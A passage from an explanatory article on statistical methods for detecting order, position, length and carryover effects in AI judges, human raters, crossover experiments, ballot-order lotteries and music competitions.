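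However, with 40 labels the rule turned the correction on for only 59% of the sets where it was appropriate. It found 76% of the best answers on average, compared with 85% if the correction had always been on. The labels also cost about ten times as much as the cheap judge's own comparisons, although an auditor can reuse the decision for similar tasks. If the labels come from a stronger AI judge that is also biased toward long answers, the rule will tend to leave that bias uncorrected.

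### Setting the length by experiment

The other solution is to show the same content in a short and a long version, which Xu and colleagues call paired rendering. Both versions have the same quality score, so quality cancels out when they are compared. The total in the formula is $c + \beta$ if the long version comes first and $-c + \beta$ if the short one does, so half the difference between the two totals is $c$.

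Each answer described the Moon in six statements, some true and some false. The long version added a clause to each statement that sounded authoritative but had no new content. With eight pairs of versions, the verdicts carried 10.8 nats of information about $c$, meaning that the best value in the tested range made them about 49,000 times more probable than the worst. With 40 pairs, they carried 172.7 nats. Treating the same verdicts as if the two versions were unrelated answers again gave exactly zero nats.

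An auditor who only wants to know whether a version's length matters doesn't need the formula. If a fair coin flip determines which version comes first, the earlier binomial test applies, with "longer" in place of "first". The test works even if the judge strongly prefers one slot, because each version is equally likely to appear in that slot.

In pairs with equal content, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated answer every time. But a judge may use length only to break ties, so this result doesn't measure how often elaboration would outweigh a real difference in quality. To measure that, the auditor can randomly choose the original or elaborated version of a new model's answer, compare it with the old model's answer, and randomize the order separately.

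Suppose the new model wins 60 of the 100 pairs that show its long version and 45 of the 100 that show its short one. Randomly redrawing which version each pair shows, while keeping the verdicts fixed, gives a p-value of just under 0.05. Neyman's method estimates that showing the long version raises the win rate by 15 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 29. If one coin flip sets the length of all the answers to a prompt, the randomization unit is the prompt.

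Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, use a similar test to separate the effect of changing a prompt from random variation between calls. They send each original prompt twice and the changed prompt at least once. If the change has no effect, it shouldn't matter which answer is labeled as the repeat of the original and which as the response to a changed prompt, so the test reassigns those labels at random. As in swap experiments, this is strictly a randomization test only if the calls are also made in random order.

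They padded the better answer as well as the worse one. A judge biased against padding will look unbiased if only the worse answer is padded, because the bias then favors the correct verdict.

### Fifteen judges and one kind of elaboration

Xu and colleagues also tested fifteen judges on sets of 30 such answers, where each answer had only one version and elaboration was nearly uncorrelated with quality by design. Five answers in each set were completely correct, and the table shows what share of them ended up in the top five:

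| Judge | Sets | Length coefficient | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | +1.78 | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | +1.45 | 64% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | 56% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% |

Correction improved the results of five cheaper judges by 20 to 32 percentage points, though only Llama and Qwen had enough sets for a significance test to detect the improvement. Judging every pair in both orders and taking a majority vote left the five judges' average at 61%, because swapping the order doesn't change a preference for length.

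GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed almost no length bias, but Opus judged only one set. A perfect score doesn't prove that a judge is unbiased, because the fully correct answers may have been so clearly better that a moderate preference for elaboration couldn't change the top five. The small coefficients are imprecise. If the quality scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 on the logit scale, a leftover correlation of 0.1 between quality and elaboration shifts the coefficient by 0.5 in a single set. Haiku's apparent bias against elaboration could therefore be partly chance.

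Observational measures can give a very different impression. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length on MT-Bench, at most about 0.01 for any of 21 judges. The judges included GPT-4o-mini, which always chose the elaborated answer when content was equal. On MT-Bench, length varies along with everything else about the answers, so other differences could hide a preference for length. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini penalized obvious filler, so it seems to prefer answers that look more substantial rather than longer answers in general.

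### When rewriting changes more than length

*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) points out that experimenters can usually randomize only whole texts, although they want to measure the effect of an underlying attribute. The randomization test is valid for the effect of replacing one text with another. If the longer version is also clearer or more accurate, part of that effect is a legitimate response to quality, and rerandomizing can't separate that part from length bias.

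When a language model rewrites a text to change one attribute, it often changes others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. A reward model (a model that scores answers, often to train other models) gave one review −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it, although the first letter shouldn't affect the score.

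The remedy is to rewrite the text a second time to restore the original attribute and compare the two rewrites. In this example both scored −5.6, so the false effect disappeared. In tests on several reward models, this method gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers. It works if rewriting introduces the same kinds of side effects in both directions and these affect the score independently of the attribute. The first condition is doubtful for length, because shortening an answer can remove facts that a second rewrite can't restore.

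Even simple rewrites need checking. In *Judging the Judges* (a different paper from Shi and colleagues' study of the same name), Soumik (2026) asked a model to expand 50 short answers, but 16 came out shorter. The formatted version of each answer was also always in slot A until Soumik added the reverse order. After Soumik corrected for both problems, three of five judges clearly preferred longer answers, and four strongly preferred answers with headings, lists and bold text to plain prose.

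Whether the preference for formatting is a bias depends on whether formatting helps the reader. Soumik's judges in most cases strongly preferred it for mathematics, but preferred it much less for creative writing, which could reflect real differences in readability. Two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. But there were only 30 pairs, one annotator was Soumik, and the annotators agreed on just 53% of the pairs.

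Tone has the same difficulty. Lukassen and colleagues tested models that return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. However, both answers reached the correct result, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. An angry or fearful rewrite could make it less so, and part of the fall in accuracy may therefore not be bias.

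*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) collects human preferences on 100 rewritten pairs for each feature and measures how often the model disagrees with the majority. This shows whether the model responds to a feature differently from people, but it doesn't identify a preference they share as a bias.

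## Experiments with human raters and the problem of carryover

An AI judge can answer the same question twice with no memory of the first time, but a person usually can't. Each item a rater sees may also change how they judge the next one. Some of the most thorough tests for such effects come from survey research, where people make a series of choices between two options and researchers randomize what the options contain.

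### Choices between random profiles

In a *conjoint* survey, respondents see two profiles, such as two candidates for office, and pick one. The task resembles choosing the better of two chatbot answers. A computer fills in each profile's attributes at random. Hainmueller and Hopkins showed 1,396 US citizens five pairs of imaginary immigrants each and asked which immigrant in each pair they would rather admit. Each immigrant had nine attributes, including profession, education and country of origin. In a similar survey by Ono and Burden, 1,583 adults each chose one political candidate from each of ten pairs.

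Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, reanalysed both surveys with a *conditional randomization test*, which redraws one part of an experiment and holds the rest fixed. To test whether respondents treat immigrants from Mexico and Europe differently, it works like this:

1. Keep every choice and every other attribute as they were.
2. In the profiles from Mexico or Europe, redraw the origin with the survey's own probabilities. These are 1/4 for Mexico and 3/4 for Europe, because the survey included three European countries.
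3. Recalculate a statistic that measures how much the choices depend on these origins.
4. Repeat many times and calculate the Monte Carlo p-value as before.

The null hypothesis is that changing an immigrant's origin from Mexico to Europe would not affect anyone's choices if the other attributes stayed fixed. The statistic can come from a machine-learning model. Ham and colleagues used a regression that searches for combinations of attributes, because origin might matter only for, say, immigrants with little education. The p-value is valid even if the regression fits badly, because the regression only supplies a number to compare across the redraws.

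The test gave a p-value of 0.042. The usual analysis, which averages over all the other attributes, gave 0.27.

### Tests for order, carryover and fatigue

Ham and colleagues used the same approach to test three assumptions that analysts of these surveys often make:

| Test | Null hypothesis | Resampling step | p-value, immigrants | p-value, candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left–right order | Swapping the two profiles wouldn't change which one the respondent picks | Flip a coin for each task to decide whether to swap left and right, keeping the same profile as the winner | 0.80 | 0.15 |
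| Carryover | The profiles in earlier tasks don't affect the current choice | Keep the profiles and choices in even-numbered tasks, and redraw the profiles in odd-numbered ones | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| Fatigue | The respondent would choose the same way if the pair came earlier or later | Keep the profiles and choices, and shuffle each respondent's task numbers | 0.45 | 0.66 |

The order test is a version of the earlier coin-flip test with a more complicated statistic. The statistic measures whether attributes count for more on one side, for instance whether being a doctor helps the left profile more than the right one. It could easily miss the simplest position effect, where respondents favour the left profile by the same amount whatever it contains. That preference would mostly appear in the regression's intercept, which the statistic leaves out.

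An auditor should therefore also count how often the left profile wins. Under the sharp null, this count follows the binomial distribution even if each person's choices are correlated. With the 6,980 choices in the immigration survey, a left-profile share below roughly 48.8% or above 51.2% would be significant at the 5% level. Zilinskas and colleagues reported a count of this kind for people comparing chatbot answers in the French chatbot arena, and found a near-even split between the two slots.

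The carryover test pairs each even-numbered task with the one before it. With five tasks per person, it can use only the 2,792 choices made in tasks 2 and 4. Its statistic measures whether the attributes in one task change the weight that respondents give to attributes in the next. For example, someone who feels they relied too much on profession last time may pay more attention to country of origin.

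This statistic excludes any direct effect of the earlier profiles on whether the respondent picks left or right, so it would have almost no power to detect people who tend to alternate between the two. This habit is plausible, and Li and Ding found something similar in AI judges, which accepted fewer proposals right after an acceptance.

The fatigue test checks whether the weight respondents give to any attribute changes as they complete more tasks, which might happen if they tire and read fewer attributes. Ham and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansak and others in which people completed up to 30 tasks and the results held up.

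### Why a large p-value is weak evidence of no effect

None of the six p-values is below 0.05. Ham and colleagues write that they are interested in accepting the null for these three hypotheses, but a large p-value can't justify that. It could mean that there is no effect, that the sample is too small, or that the statistic measures the wrong thing.

In the immigration survey, Hainmueller and Hopkins found no significant average difference between Mexican and European immigrants, and concluded there was little evidence of a penalty specific to Mexicans. A different statistic on the same choices gave a p-value of 0.042, and adding a measure of respondents' ethnocentrism reduced it to 0.019, even though fewer people had answered those questions. A different statistic might likewise detect carryover where the first one didn't.

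Sample size also affects whether a test detects carryover. Suppose respondents were 3 percentage points less likely to pick the left profile immediately after picking the left one. With 2,792 choices, even a test aimed directly at this pattern would miss it about two times in three.

A confidence interval for a specific effect is more useful here because it shows which effect sizes the data rule out. If the interval for the left profile's advantage runs from −1 to +1 percentage points, the auditor can reasonably ignore that advantage. An interval from −10 to +10 doesn't rule out a large effect, although the p-value could be the same.

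### When each rater sees both conditions

In a *within-subjects* or *crossover* experiment, each participant experiences both conditions being compared. Half of the participants, chosen at random, get the conditions in one order and half in the other. This counterbalancing should cancel the effects of order, but it doesn't always.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a checklist helps raters find errors in chatbot answers. Each rater checks one batch of answers with the list and a similar batch without it. Raters with no experience find an average of 2 errors without the list and 3 with it, so the true effect is 1 error. Raters who start without the list find 3 errors in their second task, the same as new raters using the list. But raters who start with the list remember some of it, and find 2.5 errors in their second task instead of 2.

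| Sequence | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| With the list, then without | 3 | 2.5 |
| Without the list, then with | 2 | 3 |
| Apparent effect of the list | 1 | 0.5 |

The average of the two effects is 0.75, a quarter below the true value, and recruiting more raters doesn't change that.

Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, analyse the general problem. They define carryover as the difference between a person's second result and the result they would have given in the same condition without a first task. Let $C_{01}$ be the average carryover when the control condition comes first and the treatment second, and $C_{10}$ the average carryover in the opposite order. The second period then estimates

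$$\tau_2 = \tau + C_{01} - C_{10},$$

which is $1 + 0 - 0.5 = 0.5$ in the example. If the carryover were 0.5 in both directions, it would cancel and the second period would give the right answer.

Even with equal carryover, the effect itself must be the same in both periods. If the later batches contain fewer errors, for example, the checklist will help less in the second task. The two groups must also remain comparable. Ho and Min give the example of a cancer trial in which some patients die after starting in the control group, leaving that group healthier on average by the second period. Raters who quit because they find the work tedious without a checklist could cause a similar bias.

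Ho and Min separately require that the first condition doesn't change people in ways that affect the second result, unless the analysis adjusts for those changes. Their example is a weight-loss drug that leads patients to exercise more. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, use a simpler condition. They count every lasting influence of the first period as carryover, and show that the average of the two periods is right if the average carryover is equal in the two sequences. With $\delta = C_{01} - C_{10}$, the average estimates

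$$\tau + \frac{\delta}{2}.$$

This approach still assumes the effect is stable over time, but it does not require working out every way the first task might influence the second.

Counterbalancing removes a practice effect that is the same for everyone. Suppose practice leads every rater to find 0.6 more errors in the second task, and there is no other carryover. Raters who start with the list then find 0.4 more errors with it than without it, and those who start without it find 1.6 more. The average of these two differences is 1, which is the true effect of the list. But if twice as many raters start without the list, the average over all raters is 1.2. Liu and Zhang recommend giving the two periods equal weight whatever the group sizes, which here means averaging within each sequence and then averaging the two results.

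Unequal carryover, which psychologists call *asymmetrical transfer*, has appeared in laboratory experiments on stress. In three similar experiments, volunteers worked in mild heat combined with low-frequency noise, a depressant drug or the loss of a night's sleep. Their performance in the control condition seemed to depend on which of these three was combined with the heat in their experiment.

Such a bias can create an apparent effect or reverse the sign of a real one. In the checklist example, the average would turn negative if the carryover were more than 2 errors. That's unlikely for a checklist, but Ho and Min describe a fictional opioid painkiller that works well and then causes severe withdrawal pain. In the trial, the drug appears to make pain worse because so many patients in the control condition have just stopped taking it.

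### Showing a rater the same pair twice

The most obvious way to measure a rater's position effect is to show them the same pair in both orders, as auditors do with AI judges. If raters are equally likely to remember a verdict in either sequence, as they presumably are, the carryover will be unequal.

As before, let $W(1)$ and $W(0)$ be the rater's verdicts with answer A first and second, and $\tau$ the difference between them. Suppose that on seeing the pair a second time, the rater repeats their earlier verdict with probability $m$ and otherwise judges afresh:

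- A rater who sees A first the second time saw B first before, so their expected verdict is $(1-m)\,W(1) + m\,W(0)$.
- A rater who sees B first the second time saw A first before, so their expected verdict is $(1-m)\,W(0) + m\,W(1)$.

The difference between them is

$$(1-2m)\,\tau,$$

and averaging this with the first viewing gives $(1-m)\,\tau$. If raters repeat remembered verdicts 30% of the time, the second viewing shows only 40% of the true position effect and the average shows 70%. At $m = 0.5$ the position effect disappears from the second viewing altogether. Memory pulls the second verdict towards the first one, so it makes raters look less sensitive to order than they are.

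Repeated measurement may have a similar effect in surveys. Liu and Zhang cite large experiments by Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler in which measuring the same people repeatedly gave effects about 20% smaller than measuring each person once. People's wish to be consistent could explain some of the difference, but those experiments studied political opinions rather than choices between answers.

### Testing for carryover before choosing an analysis

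In clinical trials, testing for carryover before deciding whether to use both periods is known as Grizzle's procedure, or the two-stage procedure. The analyst compares the treatment effects in the two periods. If they don't differ significantly, the analyst averages them. If they do, the analyst reports only the first.

The procedure gives misleading results even when there is no carryover. Suppose the raters who start with the checklist happen to be more careful, and find 0.4 more errors than the other group in every task. The apparent effect is then 1.4 in the first period and 0.6 in the second. The average is still the true effect of 1, because the extra care raises the error count under the checklist in the first period and under the control condition in the second. But the two estimates differ by 0.8, so the test may indicate carryover, in which case the analyst will discard the second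 period and report 1.4. The procedure therefore tends to use the first-period estimate when chance has made it wrong.

Peter Freeman demonstrated the problem in 1989 for normally distributed data with equal groups, and Liu and Zhang extend the result to more general conditions. They illustrate it with a survey in which 453 people rated, on a three-point scale, their support for spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". With data like these and no carryover gap, the procedure's 95% intervals would contain the true effect 92.4% of the time, so if the wording had no effect, the procedure would find one 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

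The error is much larger when the average carryover differs between the sequences. With a gap of 0.19 points, the intervals would contain the true effect only 43.3% of the time, and the test would usually fail to detect the gap. The test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.34 points, while the first period alone gives the same chance of detecting a treatment effect of 0.20. When Liu and Zhang subtracted 0.20 points from one group's second answers, the carryover test was still not significant.

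A large enough sample fixes the procedure, but only because the test then detects the gap nearly every time and the analyst almost always uses the first period. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, writes that one still encounters the two-stage procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's paper, and that it should not be used.

### Using only the first period

If an auditor analyzes only each rater's first task, the crossover becomes an ordinary randomized experiment. Fisher's test and Neyman's estimate then apply without any assumption about carryover, but the estimate is less precise. In the welfare survey, the standard error was 0.070 with first answers only and 0.033 with both, so an auditor using only first answers would need more than four times as many people to get the same precision.

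With few raters, the biased average can still be closer to the truth. Suppose the counts in the checklist example have a standard deviation of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.6 between a rater's two tasks. The typical error, including bias, would be:

| Raters in each sequence | First task only | Average of both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Using both periods can also make it easier to detect that an effect exists. According to *Using the Maximum Test Statistic in the Two-Period Crossover Clinical Trial*, the full crossover analysis is more powerful than the first-period analysis if carryover, as a proportion of the treatment effect, is less than

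$$2 - \sqrt{2(1-\rho)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's two results. In our example the limit is about 1.1 and the carryover is 0.5. The auditor would therefore be more likely to find that the checklist helps by using both tasks, while underestimating how much it helps.

Liu and Zhang recommend deciding in advance whether equal carryover is plausible, and reporting how the estimate changes if carryover is unequal. An auditor with an average of 0.75 can subtract $\delta/2$ for a range of values of $\delta$. If $\delta$ could be anywhere from −0.5 to +0.5, the effect is between 0.5 and 1, before allowing for sampling error.

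They also calculate how large the gap would have to be for a significant result to stop being significant. As a multiple of the estimated effect, this is

$$2\left(1 - \frac{1.96}{|t|}\right),$$

where $t$ is the estimate divided by its standard error. In eight papers with significant results, the required gap averaged 1.17 times the estimated effect, while the estimated gaps averaged 0.35 times in size. This suggests that carryover rarely changes the direction of such findings. However, Liu and Zhang included only significant results, which tend to be the more robust ones, and the estimated gaps are themselves imprecise.

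### Pauses, new random draws and different raters

A long enough pause between tasks can help if the carryover fades. After a week, a rater may well forget a verdict on one of 200 pairs but may still remember a checklist. Ho and Min warn that a pause doesn't necessarily undo changes in people's behaviour. Longer pauses also give raters more time to drop out.

Another option is to randomize each task independently, so that some raters get the same condition twice. Ho and Min call this sequential randomization. It ensures that the groups in the second period have the same mix of past experience, but it doesn't always recover the true effect. In the checklist example, there are two simple possibilities for raters who have already used the list:

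| Second task | No list before | List before, if memory always adds 0.5 | List before, if memory helps only without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the list | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| With the list | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |

If memory always adds 0.5, raters in the second period find 3.25 errors on average with the list and 2.25 without it, and the difference is the true effect of 1. If memory helps only when the list is absent, the averages are 3 and 2.25, and the difference is 0.75. That is closer to the true effect than the 0.5 from the counterbalanced design, but still too low. The second possibility seems more realistic, since a rater with the list in front of them doesn't need to remember it. With this design, the auditor can at least detect the problem by comparing the effect among raters who had the list in the first period with the effect among those who didn't.

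To measure position effects, it's usually best to show each rater a given pair only once, in a random order, so that some raters see one order and others see the reverse. This prevents raters' memory of an earlier verdict on the same pair from influencing their judgment. Differences between raters add noise, but on average they don't bias the comparison towards either order.

Each rater can still judge many different pairs if a separate coin flip sets the order of each one. The binomial test remains exact, because under the sharp null the order of one pair doesn't change any verdict, including verdicts on later pairs. If order matters, the order of one pair may also affect later verdicts through carryover, but the order of the current pair is still independent of what came before, so the comparison between orders remains unbiased for the average position effect within this kind of session.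 Since a rater's verdicts may depend on the orders of earlier pairs, the auditor should cluster the standard errors by rater.

### When AI judges have the same problem

Separate calls to an AI judge avoid carryover because each one starts from a fresh context, even if the provider stores the shared instructions.

Carryover returns if the auditor asks for both orders in one conversation. If the judge repeats its first verdict some of the time, the measured position effect will shrink, as it does with human raters. Starting a new conversation may not be enough if the system saves notes between conversations, retrieves past verdicts as examples, or includes an agent that writes its verdicts to a file and rereads them later. The auditor needs to switch off these features or clear their stored data before each call.

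However, if the judge will keep its memory in normal use, fresh calls measure the position effect of a somewhat different system. The auditor could instead start many separate sessions, each with an empty memory, flip a coin for the order of each pair in a session, and cluster the standard errors by session.

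## Lotteries that set the order in real elections and contests

Some elections and contests set an order by lottery for fairness rather than research. Researchers can still analyse the results as an experiment if they know exactly what the lottery randomized. California has used a lottery to order the names on its ballots since 1975, but the lottery involves far less randomness than one would expect from looking at the ballots.

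### One random alphabet for 80 districts

Before 1975, incumbents came first on the ballot in most of California's statewide elections. The state's Supreme Court struck down both this rule and alphabetical order, and the legislature replaced them with a lottery. Officials put the 26 letters in identical capsules, shake them and draw them one at a time. This random alphabet sets the order of the candidates in the first of 80 assembly districts. In each later district, the candidate at the top moves to the bottom and everyone else moves up one place.

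With five candidates, each comes first in 16 of the 80 districts. The alphabet determines the order in every district, so the randomization unit is the whole election, not the district. There are about 27 quadrillion ways to choose 16 districts out of 80, but the lottery can give a candidate only five of them (districts 1, 6, 11 and so on, or 2, 7, 12 and so on, up to 5, 10, 15 and so on).

Ordinary standard errors assume that each district had its own draw. Neyman's variance estimate, for example, requires several separately randomized units, and here there is only one. We can't estimate from a single draw how much the result would vary from draw to draw unless we also assume something about how the districts differ.

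The damage depends on the number of candidates. California numbers its districts from north to south. Suppose a candidate's support rises steadily from 40% in district 1 to 60% in district 80, and ballot order has no effect. With five candidates, the 16 districts that list this candidate first are spread evenly across the state, and average support there differs from the rest by at most 0.6 percentage points.

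In the 2003 recall election, 135 candidates ran for governor, so rotating the order across 80 districts left 55 candidates who were never listed first. Arnold Schwarzenegger, who won, started in 74th place and reached the top in district 74. If every ballot had 30 names on its first page, he would have been on that page only in districts 45 to 74. With the same rise in support from north to south, a candidate in his place would do 7.7 points better in those districts than elsewhere, even if order had no effect. A simple regression would give this difference a standard error of about 1 point, so it would look like overwhelming evidence of an order effect.

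### Redrawing the alphabet

Ho and Imai (2006), in *Randomization Inference With Natural Experiments*, analysed the recall by repeating the lottery on a computer. Their data recorded each candidate's page but not the position within it, so they studied the effect of appearing on the first page of the ballot. The number of pages varied by county. In the first district, one county fitted all 135 names on a single page, while another used five pages with 23 names on the first. Excluding single-page ballots left 121 combinations of county and district. Schwarzenegger was on the first page in 38 of them, but the candidate who came first in the random alphabet was in only 6.

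The test treats each candidate separately:

1. Draw a new random alphabet.
2. Put the candidates in that order in the first district and rotate them through the other 79.
3. Use each county's real page format to work out where the candidate would have been on the first page.
4. Keep the real vote shares, and recalculate the candidate's average share on the first page minus the average on later pages.
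5. Repeat 10,000 times and calculate a one-sided p-value.

Step 3 assumes that officials didn't design their pages in response to the alphabet, which is plausible because the format depended mainly on the county's voting equipment. Each redraw also moves the other 134 candidates, so strictly speaking, the sharp null is that the order of the whole ballot has no effect on this candidate's vote share.

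The p-value was below 0.1 for 59 of the 135 candidates, compared with about 14 expected by chance. All 59 were minor candidates. The tests aren't independent, because they share one alphabet. This doesn't change the expected number, but an unlucky alphabet could push the count further from 14 than 135 separate lotteries would.

To check for this kind of problem, Ho and Imai ran the same tests on variables fixed before the draw, including the number of registered voters, the proportion of men, and the Republican vote share in the 2002 election for governor. Researchers often call this a *placebo check*. The 2003 alphabet can't have affected these variables, so if many candidates had shown a significant "effect", the cause could have been a faulty draw, a mistake in the redrawing procedure or an unlucky match between the alphabet and geography. The p-values were spread roughly evenly between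 0 and 1, as they should be. The check can't rule out every problem, but here it makes geography an unlikely explanation for the 59 small p-values.

### Intervals that exclude nothing

Ho and Imai then inverted the test to get confidence intervals. The table shows 90% intervals for the effect of being listed on the first page for the top three candidates, in percentage points. The adjusted versions account for party registration, income, sex and race in each area.

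| Candidate | Regression | Redrawn alphabet | Regression, adjusted | Redrawn alphabet, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzenegger | 1.1 to 9.6 | −23.7 to 19.9 | −3.0 to 0.2 | −6.4 to 6.9 |
| Bustamante | −8.5 to 0.5 | −20.1 to 20.3 | −1.1 to 1.8 | −5.9 to 5.6 |
| McClintock | 0.5 to 3.1 | −3.5 to 6.4 | 1.6 to 3.3 | 0.4 to 3.6 |

The regression and the redrawing method start from the same estimate and differ only in how they calculate its uncertainty. The unadjusted regression suggests that Schwarzenegger gained between 1 and 10 points from being on the first page, while a logistic regression adjusted for the same variables suggests that he lost 2 to 5 points. These intervals lie on opposite sides of zero, so at least one must be wrong. Redrawing the alphabet gives a far wider interval because many other alphabets would have put him on the first page in a different part of the state,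 where his support was higher or lower regardless of page.

The paper correctly reports no significant effect for the top two candidates, but they may still have been affected, since even the adjusted intervals include a gain or loss of more than 5 points. The adjusted interval for McClintock, who came third, excludes zero, so the results don't separate minor candidates from major ones as neatly as the paper suggests.

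For 16 candidates, the interval covered every possible effect, and for one more it had only one limit. Most of these candidates had been on the first page in very few places, or had received no votes in many districts. An interval excludes a value only when the test can reject it, and sometimes the lottery has too few possible outcomes for the test to reject any value. In a race between five candidates with different initials, each candidate has five equally likely sets of first-place districts. The one-sided p-value can't be below 1/5, so a 90% interval excludes nothing, no matter how many people vote.

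Ho and Imai rightly see such intervals as a virtue of the method. The regressions showed significant effects for several of these candidates, but that precision came from the assumptions in the formulas, not from the lottery. Overall, the unadjusted regression and the redrawing method led to the same conclusion for only about 65% of candidates.

The methods also gave different results on whether appearing on the first page could reduce a candidate's votes. After adjustment, the logistic regression showed significant losses for 17 candidates and the redrawing method showed them for 2. With 90% intervals, about 7 of 135 candidates should show a significant loss by chance.

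These intervals assume that the first page has the same effect everywhere. As a partial check, Ho and Imai estimated the effects separately in mainly Republican and mainly Democratic areas for the leading candidates and some of the minor ones. The results were similar except for one minor candidate.

An evaluation of five language models has the same weakness if the evaluator shuffles them once and then rotates the order by one place for each of 500 questions. Shuffling them again after every five questions keeps the positions balanced and gives 100 random draws instead of one.

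### California elections from 1978 to 2002

Most California races have far fewer candidates than the recall, so the rotation spreads each candidate's turns in first place more evenly over the state. But fewer candidates also means fewer possible assignments, so few that redrawing the alphabet is useless for a single race. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, combined 80 races with 473 candidates. They adapted a variance estimate from *systematic sampling*, a survey method that has the same difficulty because it picks, say, every tenth household after one random start.

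They also tested whether the lottery was random. In 23 alphabets drawn since 1982, they measured how far apart each pair of letters tended to be and compared the result with simulated random alphabets. The p-value was 0.30, so they found no sign that officials had failed to mix the capsules.

Even with a fair lottery, a single race can be misleading. Krosnick, Miller and Tichy reported that George W. Bush gained more than 9 percentage points in California in 2000 from being listed first on the ballot instead of last. Ho and Imai found almost the same pattern in the share of voters registered as Republicans, which the ballot order can't have changed because people had registered before the election. With seven candidates, Bush was listed first in only 11 or 12 districts, and these happened to be much more Republican than the ones where he was listed last. Comparing the districts where he was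 listed first with all the others reduces the estimated gain to about 1 point, which is not statistically significant.

The earlier analysis also tested all seven candidates at the 10% level without correcting for the number of tests. If the tests were independent and order had no effect, there would be a 52% chance of at least one false positive. After correcting for the number of tests, Ho and Imai found clear effects only for the two candidates with the smallest vote shares. Each gained less than a tenth of a percentage point from being listed first, which is a large gain for a candidate with about 0.1% of the vote.

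The table shows the average gain from being first rather than in any other place, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The figures for party primaries are percentages of the party's own vote.

| Party | Primaries | General elections |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | 6.59 (1.42) | 0.23 (0.02) |
| Nonpartisan | 3.44 (0.78) | 1.95 (0.30) |
| Green | 3.15 (1.16) | 0.56 (0.17) |
| Republican | 2.16 (0.46) | −0.06 (0.53) |
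| Democratic | 1.89 (0.32) | 0.05 (0.46) |

The result for major parties in general elections is much more informative than the one from the recall. The 95% interval for Democrats runs from about −0.9 to 1.0 points, which rules out a large average effect. The standard errors may be somewhat too small, because races held on the same day use the same randomly drawn alphabet, and the positions of the 473 candidates therefore come from only 21 draws. However, surnames differ across races, which makes the races less dependent on each other than the number of draws suggests.

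Ho and Imai explain the pattern by suggesting that voters stop reading the ballot when the remaining names no longer seem worth the effort, and that they stop sooner if they know little about the candidates. In a general election, party labels give voters some information about every candidate, but in a primary all the candidates have the same label. The estimates fit this explanation, and the effect also tended to be larger in races with more candidates. However, the lottery randomized the order of names within each race, not the type of race, so the effect may differ between primaries and general elections for other reasons.

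According to the paper, ballot order might have changed the winner in as many as 12% of primaries (7 of 59). This is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because it counts races in which the runner-up clearly gained from being listed first and the confidence interval for that gain reached the winning margin. The figure also matters mainly for states that list the same candidate first everywhere, since California's rotation gives candidates in a typical race roughly equal turns at the top.

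All of these are position effects, because each voter sees the whole list of names on one ballot.

### Pianists who play first

At the Queen Elisabeth competition in Belgium, the jury hears the musicians one at a time. About 85 pianists take part, and the organizers draw their order at random before the competition starts. They keep that order through to the final, where twelve pianists play, two per evening.

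Ginsburgh (2003), in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, reports that among the 132 finalists of eleven piano competitions between 1952 and 1991, pianists who played on the first evening were less likely to finish near the top, as were those who played first on any evening. *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition* also found that finalists' ranks depended on the day they performed, especially in the piano contests.

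This could be a sequence effect. Jurors may compare each pianist with earlier ones, or be stricter before they know what standard to expect. Every finalist also plays the same concerto, which is new to the jury, and jurors may enjoy it more as the week goes on.

But the later performances may actually be better. By the last evening, the orchestra has played the new concerto with ten other finalists. Extra practice by the soloists is a less likely explanation, since each finalist gets one week to learn the piece. The 2026 final, for cellists, kept both this rule and the two performances per evening, according to The Strad. The random draw can show that playing early lowers a pianist's rank, but not whether the jury or the performance is responsible. Audits of AI judges avoid this ambiguity because a written answer is the same text wherever it appears.

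If the jury also marked down early performers in the preliminary rounds, the early performers who still reached the final were probably better than average, so comparing finalists would understate the disadvantage of playing early. A test of the sharp null is still valid, because if order never affected any decision, the same twelve pianists would have reached the final under any draw, and their order within the final would be completely random. A researcher could therefore reshuffle the twelve finalists within each competition, using eleven separate draws.

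Ginsburgh and van Ours, in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used the lottery to study whether a high rank helps a pianist's career or whether better pianists simply get both higher ranks and better careers. The lottery helps separate these explanations because order of appearance changes a pianist's rank for reasons unrelated to talent. The analysis that Ginsburgh describes also uses gender this way, since men and women received different ranks. But no lottery assigned gender, so this part of the argument needs the extra assumption that gender affected later success only through the ranking.

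### The first paper on the list

Every Monday, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization, emails a list of new papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) compared papers within the same weekly list, which averaged about 20 papers. They report that the first paper received 33% more views, 29% more downloads and 27% more citations.

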